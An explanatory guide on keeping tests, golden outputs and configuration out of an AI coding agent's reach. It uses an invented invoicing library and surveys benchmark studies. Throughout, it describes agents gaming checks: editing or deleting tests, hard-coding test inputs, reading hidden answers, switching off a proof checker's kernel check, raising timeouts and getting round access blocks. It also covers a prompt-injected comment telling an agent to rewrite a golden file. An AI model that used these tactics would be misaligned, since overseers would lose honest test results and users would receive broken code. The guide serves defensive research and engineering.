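# Keeping tests, golden outputs and configuration out of an AI coding agent's reach

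## What is a verification oracle, and how can a coding agent change it?

An AI coding agent is a language model with access to a project's files and to tools such as a compiler, a test framework and version control. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it edits files, runs the project's tests, reads the output and edits again. Whether the work counts as finished depends mostly on those tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that once agents write more code than a developer can review, the automated test suite is the only oversight left. But most projects keep their tests in the same folder tree as the program, and an agent that can edit the program can usually edit the tests too.

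Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the program under test, and trace the term to William Howden in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, a program, the output and the oracle that checks the output.

The verification oracle (oracle for short) is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is correct. It includes the test code, which supplies inputs and specifies what must hold, and the golden outputs, which are stored expected results for comparison with the program's actual output. It also includes the test runner, which finds and executes the tests, the scoring code, which turns the individual results into a verdict, and the configuration that controls all of these. For coding agents, this wide definition is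 more useful than a narrower one because even a good test has no effect if it never runs. DevelopSense, a blog on software testing, quotes a 1981 description by Howden in which testing needs an "external mechanism" to check output, but a mechanism in a folder that the agent can edit freely is no longer external.

### An invoicing library

Take an invented invoicing library with five files.

| File | What it does | Part of the oracle? |
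|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | Source file: computes totals and prints invoices | No |
| `test_invoice.py` | Test file: runs a sample order and compares the result with the golden invoice | Yes |
| `golden_invoice.txt` | Golden invoice for the sample order, with a total of 64.47 | Yes |
| `runner.ini` | Runner settings: which tests to collect, which failures count | Yes |
| `checks.yml` | Continuous-integration workflow: runs the checks automatically on each proposed change | Yes |

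The sample order has three items at 19.99 each, with 7.5% tax. The goods come to 59.97 and the tax to 4.49775, for a total of 64.46775, which the golden invoice correctly rounds to 64.47. The source file has a bug that cuts the total off after the second decimal instead of rounding it, so it prints 64.46 and the check fails.

An agent told to make the check pass can either correct the rounding in `invoice.py` or change the total in `golden_invoice.txt` to 64.46. Each is a one-line edit, and either one makes the check pass. After the second edit, the library still undercharges by a cent, and the test result doesn't show it.

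Barr and colleagues treat an oracle D as a partial function that takes an input and the observed response and returns true or false, or nothing in some cases. They compare D with a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The original oracle is both sound and complete on the sample order. With 64.46 in the golden file it is neither, since it accepts the wrong total and rejects the right one. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors a miss and a false alarm. If a developer later fixes the rounding, the fix will make the check fail.

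If someone instead loosens the comparison to allow a one-cent difference, the oracle accepts both 64.46 and 64.47, so it misses the fault but raises no false alarm. Deleting the test, or setting the runner to skip it, leaves D undefined for this order, and the suite passes if the remaining tests pass.

An oracle also has what Mughal and Bilal call a source of authority, meaning what one could point to in defence of its verdict. The figure 64.47 follows from a rule about tax and rounding, while 64.46 is only what `invoice.py` prints. Mughal and Bilal call the second kind of oracle implementation-derived, and point out that it can catch later changes in behaviour but not a bug already present. The golden file keeps its format and differs by only one digit, but it is no longer evidence that the total is correct.

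### The editing loop

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model running in a loop. Tools carry out the model's actions, the outcomes go back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task counts as complete.

1. The agent reads the task, say a bug report that totals come out a cent low, and then the relevant files. It writes nothing yet, though any text it reads can influence what it writes later.
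2. The agent edits files in its working copy. Unless something prevents it, it can write to all five files at this point. Only `invoice.py` needs to change.
3. The agent starts the test runner, which reads `runner.ini`, collects the tests and executes `invoice.py`. The agent can in effect write here too, and this is easy to overlook: code that it has just written is now running, usually with the same permissions as the runner.
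4. The scoring code compares the printed invoice with the golden one and reports a pass or a failure. If that code, or the file that holds its report, lies in the working copy, the agent can write to it.
5. The result goes back to the agent. After a red result it returns to step 2; after a green one it normally stops.
6. The agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal for the project's maintainers to review and merge. A server runs the checks again as `checks.yml` directs. If the server takes `checks.yml` from the proposed change, and not from the project's existing version, the agent can write the instructions for this last check as well.

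*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an example of the exposure in step 3. Its default evaluator uses pytest, a common Python test runner, which executes the submitted code and loads auxiliary files included in the submission. Either the code or these files can affect whether the submission passes, even if the original test file is unchanged.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark for the exposure in step 4. Its tasks ask an agent to improve a machine-learning model, and the script that computes the model's score is a file in the agent's workspace. In each episode, the agent proposes patches, a runner applies them, and the model is then trained and evaluated. The agents often changed how the script computed or reported the score, although their prompt asked only for a better score.

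Because of step 5, the agent can easily end up editing the wrong file. It learns that two numbers disagree, but not which one is wrong. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on how agents keep tests up to date, describes the agents it tested as reactively running tests, seeing them fail and fixing them. In one of its tasks, a change of 12 source lines required updates to five test methods across three files. The agents didn't update one outdated test because it still passed. They edit after a failure and stop after a pass, and nothing in the loop requires them to justify the expected value. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same problem more generally as a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers have implemented it. In its example, the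 evaluator wants the agent to fix an issue in the code, but the grading function only requires the unit tests to pass.

### Tampering, special-casing and reading the answers

An undeserved green check can arise in at least three ways, which need different remedies. People often lump them together as cheating or reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for).

Oracle tampering means changing the oracle so that it accepts what it would have rejected. Examples include rewriting the golden total to 64.46 and editing `runner.ini` to drop the test.

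Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, while leaving the oracle unchanged. In the invoicing library, `invoice.py` would return 64.47 for three items at 19.99 but still truncate every other total. The most elaborate example that Zhao and colleagues report is a 2,900-line "compiler" that is a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Forbidding edits to the tests does not prevent this. Zhao and colleagues instead hold back a second set of tests, which combine features that the visible tests exercise one at a time, and measure how far the pass rate drops on them.

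In the third case, the agent reads answers it was not supposed to see, such as the expected totals for a hidden set of orders or a later version of the library with the rounding already fixed. CAISI found agents looking up newer versions of the code they had been asked to repair. In another benchmark, it found that a solution string had accidentally been left in a configuration file the agents could access. Here too the oracle is unchanged. The remedy is to restrict what the agent can read.

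Protected paths, which restrict what the agent can write, address oracle tampering but neither of the other two. Atinafu and Cohen showed that tampering and reading held-out data are separate problems by running scripted attacks that tried both. When they scored runs with a clean external copy of the evaluation code, all the tampering failed and all the reading succeeded. Blocking the reading but leaving the evaluation code editable reversed the result.

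These categories can overlap in practice. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives an agent a folder with a problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a testing script, all of which the agent can view and edit. The agent can hard-code the expected answers or edit the testing files. It can also submit a solution that looks up the answers in the test-case file when it runs, which is both special-casing and reading the answers.

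Labels also vary between studies. Hamin and Edelman sort cases into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives the solution away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Grader gaming includes both hard-coding answers and bypassing the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses narrower categories. Test-oracle tampering covers assertions, snapshots and golden files, while evaluation-harness tampering covers runner settings, continuous-integration configuration and test selection. Both are oracle tampering in the broad sense, since editing `runner.ini` can make the check pass just as editing the golden invoice can. Percentages for "reward hacking" from different studies may therefore count quite different acts.

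### Why an agent edits the oracle

Many harmful edits to an oracle probably start as routine maintenance. Changing tests is a normal part of changing a program. If the maintainers decide to print the tax on its own line, the golden invoice has to change too. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that agents also changed test files in 2,176 (49.6%) of the 4,387 pull requests in which they changed source code. People change tests too. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement touched test code, compared with 59.4% of those without detectable involvement. For changes of equal size within the same project, the agents' pull requests were less likely to modify or delete existing tests. So an agent that wrongly classes the golden invoice as out of date and regenerates it from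 the program's current output is following a familiar routine in a case where it doesn't apply.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that were assigned to repair broken tests and so were allowed to edit them. After several failed attempts at one scenario, an agent removed it from the suite, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate for the rest. The paper attributes this to agents having no reliable access to the original intent behind an assertion, without which they cannot tell an obsolete expectation from a correct one.

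Pressure to pass is a different cause, although the repeated failures in that case suggest that the two causes can occur together. The agent has been told to make the tests pass but has no honest way to do so, or hasn't found one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) creates this situation deliberately. The agent must implement a function without modifying the test file it is given, but some of the test files require two different outputs for the same input, so no correct program can pass. The agent can only fail, or pass by special-casing, inspecting the tests at run time, or modifying them despite the prohibition.

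The third cause is prompt injection, in which an agent follows a stranger's instructions as though its user had written them. Agents read bug reports, code comments, third-party documentation and sometimes web pages, and strangers can write in many of these places. For example, a comment under the bug report might tell whoever handles it to change the golden invoice to match the current output, and the agent may do so.

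All three causes can lead the agent to make the same edit, changing 64.47 to 64.46 in `golden_invoice.txt`. A boundary around that file stops the edit whatever the cause. Measures aimed at one cause are narrower. A warning against cheating does little to stop an agent that has judged the golden file to be stale, and a filter for planted instructions doesn't help when the tests contradict each other. However, the boundary would also block a legitimate correction if the golden total were wrong.

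### Patches, protected paths and the gate

A patch is a set of file changes proposed together. A protected path is a file or directory that the agent's patches may not change. In the invoicing library, every file except `invoice.py` could be one. A mixed patch changes both permitted source files and protected paths, such as an edit to both the rounding code and the golden total.

Many good pull requests change both code and tests, because a careful developer adds a test along with the fix. When the Qwen Team turns merged pull requests into training tasks, it splits each one into a fix patch and a test patch. The resulting check must fail on the old code with only the test patch applied, and pass once the fix patch is added. Rewriting the golden invoice to 64.46 would not meet this requirement, because the old, faulty code would pass without the fix.

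The gate is the program outside the agent that accepts or rejects a patch. It may check the list of changed files, the test results, or both.

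## How often do agents alter their tests, and what do they do when they cannot?

Published cheating rates range from 0% to 95%, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. Agents seldom change the tests when they can pass them honestly. When no correct program can pass, many agents edit the tests or find another way to get a passing result. Most of the published rates also include cheating other than tampering with tests or expected outputs, so they are rarely the share of runs in which an agent changed a test.

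### When no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks deliberately altered so that an agent can pass the tests only by violating the written specification. The tasks come from two established collections, LiveCodeBench, where each problem needs one function, and SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source projects with many files. A language model altered the tests in two ways. In the one-off version, it changed a single expected value, as if someone had set the golden invoice to 64.50 while the written rule on tax and rounding still gave 64.47. In the conflicting version, it added a second check with a different answer, so that the same order would have to come to both 64.47 and 64.50.

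To make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the known correct fix and an empty patch against each altered test suite and dropped any task where either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. They did not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, which had no standard solutions.

The agents had full read and write access to the SWE-bench test files, but their instructions forbade changing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any pass therefore broke an instruction, so Zhong and colleagues use the pass rate as a cheating rate, with zero as the ideal.

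GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, and the eight models averaged 38%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off problems. All eight models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these rates are mostly of historical interest. The comparisons between conditions, such as strict and loose instructions, probably apply better to newer models.

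Another language model sorted the passing runs by method. Agents edited the tests, special-cased the test inputs, kept a record of earlier calls so that the same input could get different answers, or returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore edited the tests in very roughly two out of five of these tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of their passes. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again mostly edited the tests.

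Not all of those edits did harm. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a wrong assertion in a test for a machine-learning library, inverted it, and added a comment explaining why the original could not hold. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it made the test correct. *EvilGenie* makes this objection to the whole design and calls such corrections arguably desirable. In the invoicing library, an agent that fixed the rounding and changed a planted 64.50 back to 64.47 would count as cheating, even though the library and its oracle would both end up correct.

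So the experiment measures agents' willingness to edit a forbidden file more than their willingness to ship wrong code. Willingness to edit is more useful to measure for protected paths, because the gate can detect that a golden total changed, but the change alone doesn't show whether the agent judged the old total correctly.

### When an honest solution exists

The rates fall sharply on tasks that have a correct solution, as most everyday tasks do. *EvilGenie* uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. A correct program can pass the tests for 145 of them. The other nine are ambiguous, because either the checker accepts only one of several valid outputs or some test cases violate the problem statement. Each agent had ten minutes and could edit every file.

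| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems (145): hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Solvable problems: modified a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Solvable problems: deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Solvable problems: heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous problems (9): hard-coded answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
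| Ambiguous problems: modified or deleted a test file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A heuristic solution is a program that handles many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right. *EvilGenie* classifies heuristic solutions as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Claude Code's reward hacking rate is about 2% under this definition, and would be about 23% if heuristic solutions were included.

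On the nine ambiguous problems, the agents hard-coded far more often, but none changed a test file. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that the Claude models mostly edited tests on SWE-bench, despite a ban. *EvilGenie* suggests that an agent has more reason to correct an expected value that is wrong than one that is only too strict. Similar reasoning may explain why GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems but cheated on almost none of the impossible LiveCodeBench problems in a comparable setup. A hard-coded answer to an ambiguous problem is at least valid. Nine problems are too few to settle this.

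*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks: cleaning data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Every task had an honest solution, and the prompt did not mention monitoring. A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputed the results, and a separate rule-based check searched the logs for exploits. The share of runs with at least one exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Given the number of runs, the two 0% results are consistent with true rates of up to 1.3%.

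Only one of Thaman's six categories of exploit is oracle tampering. He calls it tampering, and it covers edits to verifiers, scoring scripts, configuration and other protected files. The other five are reading answers from nearby files, skipping required steps or forging their results, exploiting a lenient output parser, special-casing, and trying to crash the evaluation. Tampering made up 19% of exploits, behind skipping or forging steps (31%) and reading answers (24%). If the same mix holds in the standard environment, where the average exploit rate was 6.5%, about one run in 80 involved tampering. It was the most common category for o3 and the second most common for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, o1 and o4-mini.

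The sample also includes DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%. Thaman takes the difference between the two models' exploit rates as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, but not as proof that it causes them, since the models differ in everything that followed pretraining.

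All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the same tasks, which had more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Zhong and colleagues, however, found that agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The two results are compatible because a harder task makes an honest solution take more work relative to a shortcut, but an impossible task has no honest solution. Difficulty then only makes the shortcut harder to find, since an agent must still understand the code well enough to fool the test.

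Thaman also repeated the tasks in a hardened environment with a protected grader, strict parsing, reduced file access, verification of each step, and randomised intermediate outputs. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The protected grader and strict parsing had the largest effect on their own, lowering the rate to 3.8%. These figures cover all six categories, so they don't isolate the effect on tampering.

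### Figures for 2026 models

The newest numbers are larger, but they mostly concern other kinds of cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

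METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It published the post under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve it, and says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

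The episode shows how much cheating can distort a measurement, but not how often agents edit tests. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy the task disallows. Its two examples are a model that used intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and one that extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Both models read the answers, which write-protecting the tests and expected outputs would not have prevented.

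NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, defines cheating in an evaluation even more widely, as any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or could have known better. That definition is sensible for getting a valid measurement but less useful for deciding which files to lock.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects further results from this year. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, where it tried to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of real coding sessions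 for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions severe. None of these figures measures how often agents edited tests.

It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found the same, except for the Claude models. Zhao and colleagues, however, found smaller gaps between visible and held-out results in stronger models. The May 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* adds Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and reports no significant overall trend over time. Anthropic's reasoning models did improve, but *EvilGenie* warns that because its set of problems is fixed, the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

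### Instructions, and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four contained the same ban on modifying the tests, in capital letters. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, and the next left out the instruction to pass them. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the problems. The strictest prompt told the agent to evaluate the tests critically and, if one was flawed, to stop and explain rather than write code to fit it. GPT-5 then cheated on 1% of the problems and o3 on 33%. None of the prompts significantly affected performance on the original, solvable problems.

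The agents in this experiment couldn't edit files. They saw the tests in the prompt and sent back code, so the cheating must have been almost entirely in the submitted program. The prompts therefore changed how often agents special-cased or used similar tricks, but the result is little evidence about edits to tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where agents could edit files, the strict wording mattered much less. With a looser prompt, the cheating rate rose from 54% to 66% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.1.

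An older METR test from 2025, which Rogero reproduces, gives even less reason to rely on prompt wording. The model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when the prompt included a request not to cheat, and in 95% when it included a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Giving agents an acceptable way to fail worked better, at least for some models. Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by submitting a phrase that requests human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option also slightly lowered performance on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

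Allowing agents several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. A project that uses repeated submissions to raise its pass rate therefore also has to deal with more cheating.

### When edits to the tests no longer count

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests on SWE-bench. With full access, agents could read and change the tests. In the read-only condition, the researchers reverted any tests the agents had changed before scoring. In the hidden condition, agents could not see the tests.

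The name "read-only" is a little misleading, because the agent can still edit a file and the edit is reverted only at scoring. The condition therefore examines scoring with the original tests, not file permissions. The experiment does not show how an agent behaves after the system refuses a write.

Reverting the tests helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, and it preserved performance on the original tasks. It did not stop special-casing or the use of objects that equal everything, because agents do both in the source code they are supposed to change. In the invoicing library, restoring `golden_invoice.txt` would undo a changed total but would not remove special-casing from `invoice.py`.

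Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, since an agent can hardly special-case inputs it has never seen. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from agents that made their solution general enough to allow for unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks, probably because tests often specify details that the written task leaves open, such as the exact text of an error message. The ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* have the same weakness, since several outputs satisfy the description but the checker accepts only one. Zhong and colleagues recommend hidden or read-only tests where feasible. For ordinary development, read-only tests are more practical because developers usually want the agent to see what failed.

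Agents that cannot reach an answer in one place may also look for it elsewhere. When the Qwen Team blocked certain operations on GitHub, the code-hosting site, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Rogero's most serious case is from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. These cases suggest that locking the tests is not enough if the agent still has broad network access. They don't show that locking a test file causes this behaviour, because both concern access to information and outside systems.

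### Catching special-casing

Special-casing doesn't change the tests or their expected outputs, so checking them for edits won't reveal it. *EvilGenie* compares three detection methods: held-out tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files.

The held-out tests were 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, which the agents never saw or heard about. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one is suspect. Fourteen submissions across the three agents did this. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The method also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every visible and held-out test because the test cases did not cover the problem well. It could not catch some attempts at hard-coding either, because they failed even the visible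 tests.

The judge did better. It received the problem statement and the agent's final program, and classified the program as a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. With GPT-5 as judge, it made one false positive on the solvable problems and caught every hack that the human reviewers had found. On the ambiguous problems it made two false positives and two false negatives, nearly all of them debatable. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the sample contained only 12 confirmed cases among 308 submissions and the reviewers did not read every program that the detectors had not flagged.

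The check for edited files flagged only Gemini CLI. In one run the agent had modified the testing script, and in several others it had deleted the script after the tests passed, apparently to clean up. Its program was correct each time. The edit check is still useful because the judge was given only the problem and the solution file. If an agent had loosened a test and submitted an ordinary-looking program with a subtle bug, the judge would have had no evidence of the edit. Comparing the files takes little compute and would reveal it.

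Judges also do worse on larger, multi-file projects, where a change made only to pass a test can look like a reasonable design decision. When Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models full transcripts of attempts at impossible tasks, the models detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop a database component from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

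### What an untouched oracle still misses

The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues shows how far a program can fall short of working while still passing tests that nobody has altered. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000. The held-out tests combine features but follow from the same written specification as the visible ones. The benchmark measures the gap Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c), where s_val(c) is the share of visible tests that program c passes and s_test(c) is the share of held-out tests it passes.

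The lookup-table "compiler" scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table. A gate that uses only the visible results would also select the lookup table, however well it protects the test files.

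Such deliberate exploits were rare. Agents much more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests, which covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups individually, but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not use columns from a join. Zhao and colleagues count this failure in their reward hacking gap but say that the agent was not deliberately hacking. Many developers would call the program unfinished. The gap is better read as how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the reason.

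The gap grows with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile (the worst tenth of runs), it rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and reached 100 for those over 25,000. Individual runs vary widely around this trend (R² = 0.21), so code size poorly predicts the gap for any single project.

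To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features. They left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler, as the agent struggled to meet more demands on tightly connected code, and barely changed on several other tasks. The added tests helped where the agent was able to build the right thing but the original tests hadn't shown it what was needed.

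## Which files and settings need protection?

The result of a test run depends on helpers, settings, installed packages and the scripts that start the run as well as the tests, so locking the test folder isn't enough. To find all of these, it helps to work backwards from the result, listing every file and setting that each contributing program reads, then whatever selects or produces those, until only things the agent can't change remain.

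### Working back from the verdict

Suppose the invoicing library has grown a little. The gate accepts a patch when the server reports a pass. The server follows `checks.yml` to install the packages listed in a dependency manifest, run a build script and start the test runner with a time limit. The runner reads `runner.ini` and collects `test_invoice.py`. The test calls a shared helper, which loads `golden_invoice.txt` and checks that the printed invoice matches it within a tolerance. `invoice.py` runs only at the end of this chain.

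| File or setting | How a change can affect the verdict |
|---|---|
| Tests | Changes or removes what the run checks |
| Golden outputs | Changes the expected answer |
| Shared test helpers | Changes every test that uses them |
| Runner settings and scoring code | Changes which tests run and which failures count |
| Comparison tolerances | Lets a wrong total pass as close enough |
| Time limits | Lets slow code pass, or cuts a test off before it finishes |
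| Dependency manifests | Installs a different test runner or rounding library |
| Build scripts | Changes which code the tests exercise |
| Workflow files | Changes which checks the server runs |
| The agent's instructions and hooks | Changes what later sessions do, or what stops them |
| The list of protected paths | Removes the protection from anything above |

Scoring code is easy to forget because projects rarely edit it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped 35 tasks taken from another benchmark because the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Such a scorer would record a pass if a setting skipped the invoice test, even if the program were wrong.

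The agent's instructions and hooks affect the verdict less directly. Instructions are notes that the agent reads in each session, and hooks are scripts that the agent's software runs before or after certain actions. An instruction to regenerate the golden invoices after every change wouldn't affect today's test run, but the agent would probably follow it in later sessions. The list of protected paths needs the most care, since anyone who can edit it can unlock everything else. The best place for it is with the gate, outside the repository that the agent edits.

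Some files are hard to protect because they control how code is tested but also contain things the agent may need to change. In a Python project, `pyproject.toml` can list the packages the program needs and also set options for pytest. A bug fix may need a new package, but an agent that can edit the file to add one can also change which tests run. The project can move the pytest options to a separate protected file, or protect all of `pyproject.toml` and have a person approve new packages.

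Some settings that need protection are not stored in files. In *How to Protect Your Coding Harness from Longer Integration Test Runs*, Phoenix describes a test suite with a 120-second limit that anyone could raise by setting an environment variable on the command line. During a session with 18 failing tests, his agent was about to raise it to 180. A path rule would not have caught this, because no file would have changed. Phoenix argues that agents do this readily because raising the limit takes no effort, whereas finding the slow test uses tokens and takes them away from their task. This is one developer's experience and he gives no measurements, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

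His remedy is a hook that rejects any agent command containing the variable and returns an instruction to speed up the slow test instead. People can still raise the limit themselves. The hook also blocks the agent when a test has a good reason to be slow, such as a call to an outside service, so Phoenix grants exemptions for individual tests. The hook misses commands that change the limit without naming the variable. The gate can avoid this weakness by setting the limit itself when it runs the checks, without using any value from the agent's session.

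*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) applies a more formal version of the same method to benchmarks that score agents. Its tool sorts resources by whether the agent, the scoring procedure or both control them, then traces how the agent could influence the score. If the tool finds a relevant but unclassified file, it reports a gap instead of assuming the file is harmless. It also requires evidence that at least one honest solution remains possible, since a project could protect its oracle simply by forbidding every change.

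### Settings inside the submitted source

Zheng and colleagues report a case involving Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its small trusted core, the kernel, checks whether each proof is valid. An agent had to prove a theorem and submit its work as a patch. The checker ran in an isolated environment, where it applied the patch and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the submitted source included a setting that switched off the kernel's check and a proof that the kernel would have rejected. The rebuild succeeded and the agent received full marks.

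The isolation worked as intended, and the agent never wrote to the checker. But the agent's deliverable contained the checker's configuration. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the agent controlled something that belonged to the scoring side, and it delivered this through the only authorised route.

Zheng and colleagues object that rejecting any patch that contains this setting addresses only one symptom and leaves open how a checker should treat configuration written by an agent. A language may also have other settings that weaken its checks, and a new release may add more. In the same run, the agent also tried to edit a stored build cache but abandoned the attempt. The edit never entered the patch or affected the result, but it shows that the inventory should include build caches.

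Configuration inside the deliverable is part of the oracle, even when it sits in a source file that the agent has to edit. A path rule cannot protect those settings without also blocking the agent's edits to the file. Instead, the checker can read its strictness settings only from outside the submission, or the gate can accept only source whose embedded settings come from a short approved list. A project can also run another check that ignores embedded settings.

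The same problem occurs outside theorem provers. Phoenix's list of shortcuts includes a comment that turns off a style rule for the next line of code and a type annotation that silences the TypeScript type checker. Both are ordinary text in source files. If a project's verdict depends partly on clean reports from the style checker and type checker, the text that silences them is part of the oracle.

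The invoicing library could end up with the same fault by accident. Suppose a developer defines the tolerance, the allowed difference between two totals, in `invoice.py` because the program uses it to match payments, and the test helper imports it from there. The gate protects the test, the helper and the golden invoice, but the agent may still edit `invoice.py`, and changing the tolerance there could make the check accept 64.46. Working back from the verdict to the files it depends on would reveal this. Giving the helper its own copy of the tolerance fixes the problem.

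### Deny-lists and allow-lists

Once the inventory exists, the gate can apply it through either a deny-list, which names the paths a patch may not change, or an allow-list, which names the only paths a patch may change. For the invoicing library, the deny-list would contain every file in the inventory, and the allow-list might contain only `invoice.py`.

| Change | Deny-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
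| New source file, `tax.py` | Accepts it | Rejects it, although it may be needed |
| New settings file that the runner loads automatically | Accepts it unless someone listed the name in advance | Rejects it |
| `golden_invoice.txt` renamed to an unlisted name | Rejects it only if the gate checks the old path | Rejects it |
| `test_invoice.py` deleted | Rejects it only if the gate checks the old path | Rejects it only if the gate checks the old path |
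| Edit through a permitted path that is a link to the golden file | Rejects it only if the gate follows the link | Rejects it only if the gate follows the link |

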